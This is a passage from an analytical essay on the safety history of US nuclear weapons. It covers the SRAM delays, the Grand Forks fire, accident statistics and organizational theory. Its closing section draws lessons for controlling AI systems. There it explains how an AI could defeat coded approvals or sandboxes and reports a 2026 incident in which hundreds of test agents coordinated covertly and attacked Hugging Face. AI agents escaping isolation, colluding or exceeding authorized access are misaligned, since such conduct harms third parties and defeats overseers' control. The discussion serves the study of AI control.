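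The argument for replacement depended on replacements arriving, and they were repeatedly delayed. In 1981 or soon after, Sandia's president reported that funding problems had delayed the B28 kits by a year and that the first would reach the Air Force in April 1983. He could give no date for the Nike-Hercules warhead, although it was one of the four urgent weapons. The Army and the Department of Energy had disagreed about the design, a joint study had followed, and by the time the Army answered, Sandia's engineers were busy with new weapons. The Pentagon accepted the B61-7, a rebuilt version of one early B61, on November 15, 1985, eleven years after Fowler's letter.

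The SRAM received no safety improvements. In 1979 Wade had deferred work on it, partly because the Air Force was studying a different missile. Seven years later, whether to improve it still depended on a successor. The US Departments of Defense and Energy's *Annual Report to the President on Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1987) describes a safety improvement that officials were holding in reserve in case the new SRAM II was late.

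### The fire at Grand Forks

On September 15, 1980, three days before the socket fell at Damascus, a B-52 on alert caught fire at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. War History Online's *A B-52 Bomber Fire Almost Caused a Chernobyl-Like Incident in North Dakota* lists the plane's weapons as eight SRAMs and four B28 bombs. Sandia had asked for changes to both types in 1974, and the first B28 refit kits were still more than two years away.

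Prairie Public's *January 27* (2023) says a strong wind turned the fire into a "giant flamethrower." The crew jumped clear and ran. Firefighters hosed down the bomb bay while its paint bubbled and peeled. People at the base called Strategic Air Command and Boeing, which built the aircraft, but nobody knew what to do. The fire burned for about three hours. The Seattle Times' *Nearly A Nuclear Disaster* (1991) reports that the southwest wind kept the flames away from the weapons.

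Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore laboratory, had been on the distribution list for Fowler's letter. In 1988 he told a closed session of a Senate subcommittee what might have happened if the wind had shifted during the B-52 fire. The War Zone's *The Time When A Burning B-52 Nearly Caused A Nuclear Catastrophe* quotes him as saying that the result "in one respect could be probably worse than Chernobyl." He expected that the fire would have set off the weapons' high explosive and spread plutonium over 60 square miles of North Dakota and Minnesota, with about 75,000 people nearby.

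Batzel was describing contamination, not a nuclear explosion, and newspapers tended to drop his words "in one respect." The zone that Soviet authorities evacuated around Chernobyl was far larger than 60 square miles, but his figure is plausible for an accident involving several weapons. The physicists who advised Congress in 1990 estimated that one typical warhead could contaminate about 40 square miles downwind if its explosive detonated, but less than half a square mile if the explosive only burned. Insensitive explosive was meant to limit contamination by preventing detonation in an accident.

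Nobody can say how likely a nuclear explosion would have been. The weapons threatened by the fire had no strong links, and they contained the kind of wiring that Sandia's engineers had been burning in their laboratory. The engineers had already said that they could not calculate the result of burning it.

### Off the alert bombers

In his 1987 history, Brodie judged that the changes agreed in 1979 had left the stockpile in an "improved safety position," but he still worried about the same four urgent weapons. He also thought the deeper problem would remain as long as the military kept assembled weapons on alert, because any such weapon had a "nonzero probability" of exploding unintentionally. Since the Pentagon considered alert necessary, preventing such an explosion depended mainly on weapon design.

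Outside panels had started to agree with the engineers. In 1985 a presidential task group under William Clark, a former national security adviser, found it "distressing" that nobody had begun modifying weapons until 1984, although the technical means had existed since 1973. In 1988 the Energy Department asked Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who had worked in the White House, to lead another review, in which Peurifoy took part. Moe's panel wrote that attention to safety had "waned" and that the potential for an accident would stay "unacceptably high" until the problems were resolved.

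The engineers' standing was insecure even among their colleagues. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, records that other laboratories challenged Sandia's role in nuclear safety between 1977 and 1981. In 1989 Sandia reviewed its practices for raising safety concerns. That spring Peurifoy got half an hour with Senator John Glenn, who was visiting the laboratory. Glenn took the matter to the secretary of energy, James Watkins.

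It became public in May 1990, when *The Washington Post* ran a series of articles. At a Senate hearing that month, scientists unanimously recommended taking the SRAM off alert bombers. The Roanoke Times (1990), which carried the *Post*'s report, said their testimony was impromptu and seemed to surprise both departments. The same day, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), Defense Secretary Dick Cheney defended the W88 as safe "when properly and safely deployed." In June he ordered the SRAM off the alert bombers while the Air Force studied it. The order came more than fifteen years after Fowler's letter and required no new hardware.

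Officials could act quickly when a problem was narrow. In early 1988 the laboratories discovered a flaw in the W79, a nuclear artillery shell, and technicians soon modified the shells. The physicists who reviewed the stockpile in 1990 praised that response and contrasted it with the long neglect of other weapons.

### The Drell panel

Those physicists were Sidney Drell of Stanford, Charles Townes, and John Foster, who had studied coded locks for Congress thirty years earlier. The House Armed Services Committee published their unclassified findings in December 1990. At the beginning of that year, 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had strong and weak links, and 25 percent had insensitive explosive. The rest of the stockpile was waiting for retirement or repair.

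The panel also reported that some warheads carried a higher risk of unintended nuclear detonation than the laboratories had believed. Until about 1987, designers could simulate an accidental explosion in only two dimensions. Faster computers then made three-dimensional simulations possible, and these showed that the older models were inadequate and sometimes misleading. Drell and his colleagues put the details in a classified section, but the finding shows why the laboratories needed to understand how these warheads could behave in an accident and could not rely on their good record.

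They did not think Walske's limits could settle the matter. They wrote that nobody can foresee every kind of accident, and that it is physically impossible to confirm a risk of one in a million or one in a billion for all of them. Instead, they advised collecting data, finding the largest sources of risk, and removing them. The House Armed Services Committee's report argues that in any dispute, the burden should lie on "proving the system to be safe." This reversed the reasoning of the officials who had asked for more studies in the 1970s.

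Much of the report is about who should prove that weapons are safe. The armed service that used a weapon chaired the two groups that reviewed its safety, and most of their members reported to that service. The panel called this a career conflict of interest. It recommended "red teams" of experts from outside the design team, who would look for overlooked dangers and could take a dispute as high as the secretaries of defense and energy. It also wanted an independent advisory committee, and an Energy Department chairman for the top weapons council when it discussed safety. But the Energy Department's own senior weapons post had been vacant, or filled only temporarily, for more than three years.

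Drell and his colleagues wanted strong and weak links in every weapon, and insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits in every weapon carried by aircraft. They thought taking the SRAM off alert was not enough because crews might load it again in a crisis, when they would be under the greatest stress. For future weapons, they suggested studying designs that kept the plutonium in a hardened capsule, apart from the explosive, until someone armed the weapon. Designers had abandoned that kind of separation in the 1950s to increase readiness.

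On September 27, 1991, with the Cold War ending, President George H. W. Bush announced that he was taking the strategic bombers off alert. He also canceled the planned replacement for the SRAM, a missile whose repairs officials had been postponing. The military retired many of the old weapons without ever making them safe, and a few years later the Los Alamos Study Group found that retirements had mostly resolved the panel's concerns.

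## Whether military ownership and secrecy reduced the risk or hid it

In 1974, Sandia asked the government to fix or retire the SRAM missile, but it stayed on alert bombers until 1990. The government did replace the Mark 39 bomb's arming switch, before the public had heard of the problem. The same establishment owned both weapons and kept both problems secret. This arrangement is securitized ownership, in which military and security bodies control a dangerous technology and judge its risks in secret. Its defenders and critics can each cite one of these cases, so whether it reduced the risk depends largely on which was typical.

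### Six dangers compared

| Danger | Who saw it early | Who could order a fix | How long the fix took | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 39 arming switch | The weapons program, by January 1960 | The AEC and the military | More than a year | In outline by 1983; Sandia's own judgment in 2013 |
| Weak custody of American weapons in Europe | Iklé in 1958, the Joint Committee in 1960 | The president | About 14 years from Kennedy's order to the last lock | By 1965, from the press |
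| Plutonium from crashes on airborne alert | The AEC's chairman, in 1958 | The president and the secretary of defense | Ten years | In 1966, after Palomares |
| Titan II leaks | Crews and neighbors, by 1978 | The Air Force and the president | Nine years to the last retirement | As the leaks happened, in part |
| Old bombs and the SRAM | Sandia, in 1974 | The secretary of defense | More than 15 years for the SRAM | In May 1990 |
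| Live warheads leaving Minot | A maintenance supervisor, who knew the pylon was not ready | The deputy chief she telephoned | More than 36 hours to find the warheads | Six days after the flight, through a leak |

In each case, someone inside the system saw the problem before the event that made it famous, but the warnings had to persuade different people. The engineers who wanted a new switch for the Mark 39 had to convince the people who approved modifications. Fowler, who wrote a letter about the older weapons, had to convince officials for whom acting on it would have meant taking a missile off alert or paying to rebuild one they planned to replace.

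Lost readiness explains the delays better than secrecy alone, because most of these dangers, including the one in the Mark 39, were secret at first. The Mark 39's new switch left the bomb just as quick to use, but ending airborne alert, retiring the Titan II and unloading the SRAM all meant giving up forces that were ready to fire. In those three cases, the public knew of the danger before the government acted. Publicity may have forced the decisions, or the decisions may have taken so long that the public found out first.

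### Thirty-two accidents or a thousand

The Pentagon's official list covers 32 accidents from 1950 to 1980. According to Unredacted's blog post *Document Friday narrative summaries of accidents involving nuclear weapons* (2013), the Pentagon prepared the list in response to the explosion at Damascus. The Air Force had already released 26 of the summaries in 1977, so at most six were new, including the one about Damascus.

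The Department of Defense defined an accident by its result, such as a weapon burning, its high explosive going off, contamination, a crew jettisoning or losing a weapon, or a "public hazard, actual or implied." These results are a poor guide to how near the weapon came to a nuclear explosion. In Drollette's *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser says that 16 of the 32 accidents could not have produced one, in some cases because the bomb had no core. He gives the Pentagon some credit for including them. But he says the same definition would exclude a lightning strike on a Jupiter missile, which could be far more dangerous than dropping a bomb without a core into the sea.

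The list omits an accident at Lakenheath in England, and the omission is hard to defend. In January 1959, a pilot at a Pacific base pressed the starter button of an F-100 fighter during a practice alert, and the aircraft dropped its external fuel tanks, which exploded and burned. That accident is on the list, even though the bomb under the wing had no core anywhere near it. Two years later, days before Kennedy's inauguration, nearly the same thing happened to an F-100 at Lakenheath. This time the fire engulfed a Mark 28 hydrogen bomb, and firefighters put it out before the high explosive could detonate. A burning weapon would seem to meet the list's definition of an accident, but according to Schlosser the US and British governments both denied that it had happened. The two accidents also raise doubt about whether lessons were learned from the first, since the same fault apparently caused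 another fire around a nuclear weapon in the same type of aircraft.

The list also includes five accidents in 1950 and then none until March 1956. Missing reports seem a likelier explanation than a lull in accidents, because the arsenal was growing quickly in those years. The researchers who compiled the list acknowledged that reporting rules had varied among the services, especially early on, but thought it unlikely that they had missed anything.

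The researchers also removed two events from an earlier Pentagon chronology. One removal was reasonable, because a supposed Titan I fire in Washington State had turned out to be a small rocket motor firing without damaging the missile. The other event occurred in Florida in 1966, when a warhead came off a Navy Terrier missile, fell about eight feet and was dented. The researchers reclassified it as a "significant incident."

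The government's internal records contain many more events of this kind. Schlosser obtained a 225-page Defense Department document, dated October 1967, that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents between July 1957 and March 1967, or about two a week. Many were trivial, but Nextgov's *Q&A* (2013) repeats some of the worse ones from his book. A fighter released a Genie rocket by mistake onto a weapon trailer, an aircraft carrier's elevator crushed a Boar missile, and corroded explosive bolts went off and blew the warhead off a Jupiter missile.

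A separate report ordered by Sandia in 1970 found that at least 1,200 weapons had been in "significant" accidents and incidents between 1950 and March 1968. According to the Los Angeles Times, Schlosser's book gives a figure of at least 700 such events, involving 1,250 weapons. The two accounts are roughly consistent, since one accident can involve several weapons.

Peurifoy and Stevens first saw the 1967 document decades later, when Schlosser showed it to them. They were upset to find many events in it that they had never heard of. The military had evidently thought these events too minor to report to the people who designed the safety devices. Sandia had collected the significant cases by 1970, but a designer may learn a lot from an event that an officer finds trivial, such as a switch that moved when nobody touched it.

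### What the absence of explosions can prove

Suppose every accident carries the same independent chance *p* of a nuclear explosion. The chance of no explosion in *n* accidents is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often use the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), as an upper bound, because any higher value would make a record with no explosions less than 5 percent likely.

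| What counts as a trial | Number of trials | 95 percent upper bound on the risk per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Listed accidents that might have gone nuclear | 16 | 17 percent |
| All listed accidents | 32 | 9 percent |
| Significant accidents and incidents to 1968 | 700 | 0.43 percent |
| Weapons involved in them | 1,200 | 0.25 percent |

Even the lowest bound is 2,500 times the one-in-a-million limit that Carl Walske set for accidents in 1968. The true risk may have been far below all these figures, but the lack of explosions can't establish that.

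The larger counts are less reassuring than they look, because they lower the bound for each incident but not for the whole arsenal. In every row, the number of trials multiplied by the bound is about three. The record is therefore just about compatible with a level of risk at which the country should have expected three accidental nuclear explosions and was lucky to have none.

The trials also carried unequal risks, because a dented Terrier warhead is not as dangerous as a hydrogen bomb that goes through its arming sequence as it falls. If only ten of the 1,200 weapons were in serious danger of exploding, the upper bound on the risk for each of those ten is 26 percent, and the other 1,190 provide almost no evidence about it. The trials were not independent, since the four bombs at Thule went through the same crash. The weapons also changed, so twenty years of accidents with bombs that lacked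 strong and weak links don't show how bombs with them would behave, or the reverse.

The incident reports are more useful for identifying particular weaknesses. Schlosser found a document describing a rocket-propelled version of the Mark 7 atomic bomb that a crew unloaded from a Navy aircraft in the spring of 1960 with its X-unit charged. The X-unit stores the electricity for the detonators, so the bomb's firing system was ready. Harold Agnew told him he had watched handlers at a NATO base that year pull the arming wires out of a Mark 7 as they unloaded it, which started the arming sequence. An engineer could use either report to find and fix a fault without knowing the odds. Schlosser believes crews rarely wrote such mistakes down, so the internal tallies are probably too low as well.

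### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

Social scientists have argued for decades about whether any organization can run a technology like nuclear weapons safely. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, with tight coupling, where one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the way the system is built, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex.

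Other researchers, led by Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that had gone a long time with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews, to learn what they did right. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a blog essay, lists the conditions this school considers important, including backup channels, authority for the people closest to the danger, constant training, a culture that puts safety first, and learning from near misses.

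In *The Limits of Safety*, Scott Sagan tested high-reliability theory against Charles Perrow's normal accident theory. He chose nuclear weapons because they should have been the best case for high-reliability theory. Leaders cared intensely about avoiding an accidental war, money was plentiful, and the military could train, isolate and discipline its people in ways no civilian employer could. If serious close calls kept happening even there, Perrow's theory would have passed a hard test.

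Sagan found a number of cases in which a safeguard created a new hazard. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. The sabotage alarm worked in Duluth, but it also rang at an airfield two hundred miles away in Wisconsin, where it wrongly signaled that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and someone had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

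Sagan's abstract, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons why such organizations cannot be made fully safe. Redundant devices can fail together, failures spread quickly, and the members' "parochial interests" keep them from learning from accidents. The third reason adds organizational politics to Perrow's engineering explanation. An organization learns from an accident only if someone reports it honestly, and the people who know most about it are often those a report would embarrass. Sagan concluded that misunderstanding, political maneuvering and even cover-ups had limited what anyone learned. The denials over Lakenheath are a good example.

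La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man. His school, he said, had described how some organizations achieve good records and never claimed that the right culture would prevent every accident. He also thought the two theories shouldn't be treated as rivals. This is a fair defense of the research, but it makes the school's claims harder to test. Strategic Air Command met some of the conditions, such as training, and failed others. At Damascus, the people closest to the missile had to wait for decisions from headquarters in Nebraska. If such a failure means SAC was never a high-reliability organization, then neither its accidents nor its lack of accidental nuclear explosions can count as evidence for or against the theory.

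A different objection comes from engineers. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that Perrow put nuclear weapons among the most complex and tightly coupled systems, yet none has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged an industry's complexity partly by how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. They are equally critical of high-reliability theorists for citing air traffic control. It is safe, they argue, largely because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled, keeping aircraft far apart and dividing the sky into separate sectors, so its record doesn't show that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe.

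Leveson and her colleagues also note that Sagan's close calls can support either theory, since a reader may see in them either good luck or defenses that held. Asking what kept each accident from getting worse, and whether it would work again, makes the choice less arbitrary. At Palomares and Thule, the high explosive in six bombs went off without a nuclear yield, as the designers intended. At Goldsboro, the switch that held was of a type that had moved by accident before. In Wisconsin, a person in a vehicle reached the runway in time. Palomares and Thule are evidence of a sound defense, while the outcomes at Goldsboro and in Wisconsin depended more on luck.

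"Inevitable" is also vague unless it comes with a time period. An accident with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 63 percent chance of happening within a century. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the chance over a century is about one in ten thousand. Either accident will happen eventually if the yearly risk stays the same, but only the first should worry anyone planning for the next few decades.

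The engineers' most useful point for nuclear weapons is that reliability and safety are different things. The Titan II could reliably launch in under a minute because it kept its propellants aboard, but those propellants were dangerous. The engineers write that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Removing the hazard usually works better. The military did this when it kept cores apart from bombs in the early 1950s, and again when it ended airborne alert and took the bombers off ground alert. Each of these measures prevented accidents more surely than another safety switch could have, but left fewer weapons ready for immediate use.

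### The case for the owners

The best argument for military ownership begins with its safety record. Schlosser, one of the system's best-known critics, says that the United States built almost 70,000 nuclear weapons and that none went off by accident. He calls this "an incredible record of success." He acknowledges a fair amount of luck but also credits the skill of the laboratories' designers and the discipline of the armed services.

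That discipline was often visible after an accident. In December 1964, a reentry vehicle containing a warhead came loose from a Minuteman missile in South Dakota and fell about 75 feet to the silo floor. According to the National Security Archive, a Sandia report found that a serious mishap could have happened during the recovery if the technicians had not carefully isolated the warhead from static and other electricity. They had the training and time to do this properly.

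Government ownership also gave safety engineers unusual stability. Stevens recalls that funding for weapons research and development stayed roughly constant in real terms for decades after 1958. Engineers expected to spend their whole careers on the work, and Sandia could call them back years later if one of their designs developed a fault. Military officers and political appointees came and went, so Sandia often had the longest institutional memory in the program. A private company under pressure from investors might not have kept paying engineers to check the safety of a bomb it had delivered fifteen years earlier.

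The weapons program faced no commercial pressure, but competition with the Soviet Union still limited the time its designers had. Each year the president approved a plan for the stockpile, and the AEC turned it into a delivery schedule. Stevens writes with pride that Sandia treated those dates as absolute and, to his knowledge, never missed one.

Secrecy also improved safety by keeping the details of arming systems from thieves and saboteurs. And officials inside the closed system could still correct its faults without press coverage or a senator's intervention. A safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile, found that a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with metal shields around the launch circuits and cause an unauthorized launch. Richard Shay, an AEC official, thought the Navy's proposed changes were inadequate, and Walske, by then the defense secretary's assistant for atomic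 energy, agreed with him. The Navy had to make changes across the fleet that cost millions of dollars, and Shay got a raise.

### The case against them

Critics reply that the same organizations set the readiness requirements, judged the resulting risk and decided who could see the evidence. Schlosser says that in the 1950s the military was taking weapons out of storage bunkers and putting them on aircraft for ground alert without the knowledge of the laboratories' designers, whom nobody had consulted. The safety specialists cannot have been unaware for long, because Carlson's survey of February 1959 discussed weapons in a high state of readiness, but by then the designs were already in production.

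Operators could also take a safety proposal as an insult. When Sandia offered the Air Force sensors that would keep a missile's warhead from arming before launch, Sandia's staff tactlessly called them "goofproofers." The officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, treating a technical question as a matter of honor.

The reaction to the Fowler letter was worse. Sandia's engineers mounted burned and crushed weapon parts on a board and took it to briefings to show officials what a fire did to the safety devices. Stevens writes that Donald Cotter, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the AEC, and other defense officials became so angry that their comments "defied reason." They took the briefing as a challenge to their management of the stockpile. Stevens was on one side of this dispute and concedes that people could interpret parts of the story differently. But the services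 did not begin the modifications until 1984, which supports his account.

Official channels also filtered what reached the president. In 1989 Sandia's staff tried to include the SRAM in their contribution to his annual safety report. Stevens describes a "wall of resistance" from junior military officers on the staffs of the Defense and Energy Departments. A president who read only the official report could have missed the main dispute over the safety of US nuclear weapons. By Stevens's count, the Pentagon could win votes five to one or six to two on the committees that handled weapon safety below cabinet level, and the Energy Department had no veto.

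The government kept documents classified after any military reason for secrecy had passed. Schlosser requested documents about half-century-old weapons that were no longer in the US arsenal, and concluded that officials were often protecting their agencies from embarrassment. He also observes that the Air Force tended to punish the technician who used the wrong tool and spare his superiors. That gives technicians a good reason to hide mistakes, and a safety program depends on people reporting them.

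None of this proves that secrecy raised the chance of an explosion. A missing report raised the risk only if someone would have read it and fixed the fault. The SRAM is the clearest case in which officials were warned and left the weapon on alert anyway, and the main problem there was that nobody outside could object.

### Dissenters and civilian checks

A third explanation is that the credit belongs to people who challenged the system from within and to the civilians who could overrule it. The last two years of the SRAM dispute are a good test of this because Stevens recorded them in detail.

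Early in 1988 Peurifoy wrote to Troy Wade, the Energy Department's acting head of defense programs, inviting the government's top weapons council to Sandia for a briefing, but got no reply. In March Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with the undersecretary of energy, who agreed that it was serious and said Wade was the person to act on it. Wade and Robert Barker, his counterpart at the Pentagon, then exchanged letters that Stevens calls evasive. Shortly before leaving in the spring of 1989, Welber signed another letter of concern. His staff had drafted it for the undersecretary, but Welber softened the wording and sent it to Wade to stay on good terms with his immediate superiors. He got no reply to that letter.

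Senator Glenn's visit that April brought the issue to the secretary of energy. Gordon Moe, who had led the 1988 safety review, was to brief the secretaries of energy and defense, and insisted that Peurifoy attend. Peurifoy's boss refused to approve the trip, and Sandia's new president, Al Narath, wanted him at a staff meeting that day. Narath relented after some discussion. The Senate testimony, the *Washington Post* story, and Defense Secretary Cheney's order to take the missile off the alert bombers followed a year later. In July 1990 a joint study by the two departments confirmed with numbers that the weapon was not safe enough, as the Energy Department's member of an earlier safety group had written in a minority opinion. Cheney made his order permanent in December.

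The dissenters had been right for about fifteen years, but their warnings got the missile moved only after a senator and a newspaper backed them. Dissent also harmed the people involved. Moe's firm did much of its business with the military, and Stevens believes that Moe's persistence displeased its clients. Moe left the company for a time.

Soldiers and civilians were on both sides of these disputes. Wade, who ignored the warnings, was a civilian, and so were the managers who tried to keep Peurifoy at home. In the 1980s Stevens dissented from the Army's plan for the Pershing II missile because its launch exercises ran the real countdown and stopped it one second before takeoff. An Army captain, John Wagner, solved the problem with a safety device in the missile's first stage that would respond only to a coded signal. The important difference between the Polaris and SRAM cases was how easily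 the objector could reach someone willing to act. Shay had to persuade one senior official, who agreed with him, while Peurifoy had to get past several who did not.

Congress might have shortened that route. Schlosser thinks that oversight weakened when Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977, because its members had specialized in the subject. The committee had inspected bases in Europe and pressed for locks. But it still existed for more than two years after Fowler's letter, and no repairs began in that time. Schlosser says that Congress did not hear about the safety problems for years, and the committee could not press for repairs to faults it did not know about.

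Outside oversight also has drawbacks. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the Energy Department's weapons plants. Stevens complained that none of its first five members had worked on developing or producing a weapon. Their experience was mostly with reactors, and he feared they would impose reactor methods on a different problem. But he also said the board's pressure helped end a stalemate among the department's laboratories and field offices over new safety standards.

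In the available cases, ownership by the security establishment seems to have reduced the risk when a repair cost only money, as with the Mark 39 and the Polaris, and to have prolonged it when a repair lowered readiness, as with the SRAM and airborne alert. In the latter two cases, the balance between readiness and safety changed only when civilians with their own authority, foreign governments or the press intervened. Internal dissent mattered in all four cases because without it no one else would have had anything to act on.

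### What evidence would settle it

This judgment rests on a biased sample, because disputes become famous when someone leaks them or when a missile explodes. If engineers reported a fault and the Air Force fixed it within days, the only record would be a classified memo. A complete list of safety warnings, with the date of each warning and repair, would help correct this bias. If officials fixed most faults promptly and in secret, the SRAM was an exception and the owners deserve more credit. If repairs clustered after accidents and press reports, the critics are right. If repairs instead followed the appointment of people like Shay and Walske, whether or not the public knew about the faults, the credit belongs to the dissenters and the civilians who listened to them.

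A second kind of evidence would help measure how much the clean record owes to luck. The government could burn and crush the electrical parts of retired weapons in large numbers and publish how often they would have sent power to the detonators. Sandia did some of this work in the 1970s, but the stockpile reviewers of the time still could not say how unsafe any weapon was. The record would owe a great deal to chance if one old bomb in fifty would have armed itself in a fire, but much less if none in ten thousand would have, since the weapons would then have been safer than their designers knew.

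Comparisons with other countries would also help. The Soviet Union, too, kept its weapons under secretive military and security bodies, but it had no free press or independent legislature. Schlosser guesses from its poor industrial safety that it had many serious accidents. If Soviet archives showed a rate of close calls similar to the US rate, that would suggest outside checks matter less than American critics believe. A much higher rate would support the critics. The comparison would have to account for differences in weapon engineering, which affect accident rates under any political system.

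Some of the American evidence already exists in the classified version of Stevens's history. In the pared-down version, he advised readers with the right clearance to use the classified one, because it includes the outcomes of disputes he had to leave out.

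## What the record can and cannot teach about uncontrollable AI

People who draw lessons about AI from nuclear weapons rarely use the accidents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that use nuclear history to suggest how to govern AI. It sorts them into four areas: the first years after the discovery of fission, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, and safety regulation within one country. The studies of safety regulation, where accidents would seem to belong, take their lessons from nuclear power plants, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. Weapon safety comes up only under strategy, through Jeffrey Ding's work on sharing locks with rivals, and the review mentions no bomber crashes or missile explosions.

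Her search method may explain part of the gap. Her example search terms include "arms control," "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace," but none concern accidents. At least one of the 43 studies is also closer to the subject than her summary suggests. In that study, Matthijs Maas argued in 2019 that many military AI systems will remain prone to what Charles Perrow called normal accidents.

Power plants are a more reassuring precedent than bombs because they have an outside regulator. To run a reactor in the United States, a company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian agency that does not own the reactor. The organizations that owned the bombs mostly judged the risk themselves. Hatz describes the studies of domestic regulation as "quite optimistic" that AI can build on proven methods. But we can learn little from those methods alone about how an organization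 behaves when no outsider can demand to see its evidence.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it also shows what does not work. One of her examples is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The accident record can likewise show what does not work in safety.

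### A permissive action link for AI

AI researchers borrow one device from this history, the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that keeps a weapon from arming. Ding connects "permissive action links for AI" with Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*, Matheny also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise on AI and defense.

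In 2021 the commission recommended something close to a PAL for weapons that use AI. The published summary, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, does not use the term, but it urges the government to "double down" on standard ways to keep unauthorized people from using or reprogramming such a weapon. The commissioners were thinking of terrorists and other outsiders. They were less worried about American weapons going wrong in American hands, and judged that the Defense Department's existing procedures could ensure that these weapons were safe and reliable.

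A lock of this kind would stop a thief from using an autonomous weapon, but it would not stop the weapon from attacking the wrong target after its owner had switched it on.

Four years later, in January 2025, RAND used the PAL for a different purpose in a commentary on whether to work with China on AI safety. Matheny had become RAND's president in 2022. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the sharing of PALs with the Soviet Union as a case in which the United States made itself safer by making a rival safer. It attributes the sharing to earlier contact between experts on the two sides, and the failure to share with China and Pakistan to the lack of such contact.

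*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses the same precedent but notes that the early locks revealed few secrets. Many AI safety methods would reveal more, because they also make models more capable. RAND gives the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which can make it more obedient to any set of values, including those of the Chinese Communist Party. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could be turned into training material for them. Some research into how models work internally has led to more efficient designs.

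RAND also worries that a safer system may encourage its owner to take more risks. American officials had feared that PALs would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. Hatz describes a model of a technology race by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because developers then release less mature systems sooner. PALs had a similar effect on American generals in Europe, so this is one of the better-supported lessons of the record.

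Both works conclude that rivals should start with less revealing subjects. Bucknall and colleagues favor shared protocols and ways of verifying agreements. RAND prefers nontechnical topics such as incident reporting, where it thinks the United States could learn from China, whose three existing AI regulations all require some form of it. The argument began with a lock, but that recommendation is closer to the regular supply of accident reports that Sandia's engineers had wanted.

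### Two people to approve a copy

AI companies have also adopted a version of the two-person rule. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among its new security measures. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Two-party authorization prevents an employee from accessing them without another's approval.

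Software can enforce this rule more strictly than the Air Force could at Minot. A crew there could tow away a pylon of missiles without checking it, whereas software can block the release of a file until a second person approves. But it cannot make that person read the request. Employees who approve dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them, as the crews at Minot stopped looking through the missiles' windows.

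The measure also targets thieves and disloyal employees. A model already running with access to tools and a network may be able to do harm without anyone moving its weights. As companies hand more work to AI systems, the second reviewer may itself be an AI. If the same model writes and reviews a request, the review shares the model's faults and adds little protection.

### A bomb does not respond to its safeguards

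Many AI researchers worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Neither a PAL nor a second signature addresses this directly. The devices designed to prevent a nuclear detonation in a crash or fire are a better comparison, because they also had to work when nobody had done anything wrong.

| Nuclear safeguard | What it guards against | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
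|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | A person without the code | Limits on who may use or copy a model | The model can misbehave for an authorized user |
| Two-person rule | One careless or disloyal person | Two-party authorization | An AI may act too fast for either person to notice |
| Metal case around the firing parts | Stray electricity from outside | A sandbox, a closed-off computing environment | The danger is inside and may look for a way out |
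| Strong link with a coded signal | A short circuit | Human approval before a risky action | A short circuit does not try to imitate approval |
| Storing the core apart from the bomb | Almost any accident | Withholding network access and tools | Comes closest, but makes the system less useful |

The difference between an accident and an uncontrolled program is clearest in the strong link, a switch that closes only when it receives the right one of about 17 million signal patterns. A burning wire is very unlikely to produce that pattern. A program that could try a thousand patterns a second would get through all of them in under five hours, unless the switch limited the number of tries, and it would need only one try if the pattern was written down somewhere it could read.

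This problem has already arisen. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. (Agents are AI models that can take actions on a computer by themselves.) METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

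The numbers also show why adding up small probabilities is even riskier for AI than it was for bombs. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of joining an attack. On average, about one will join, and there is a 30 percent chance that none will. When about 700 join, either each agent's chance was far higher or the agents influenced one another. Two bombs on the same aircraft could fail together because they went through the same crash, but AI agents can also persuade one another to act.

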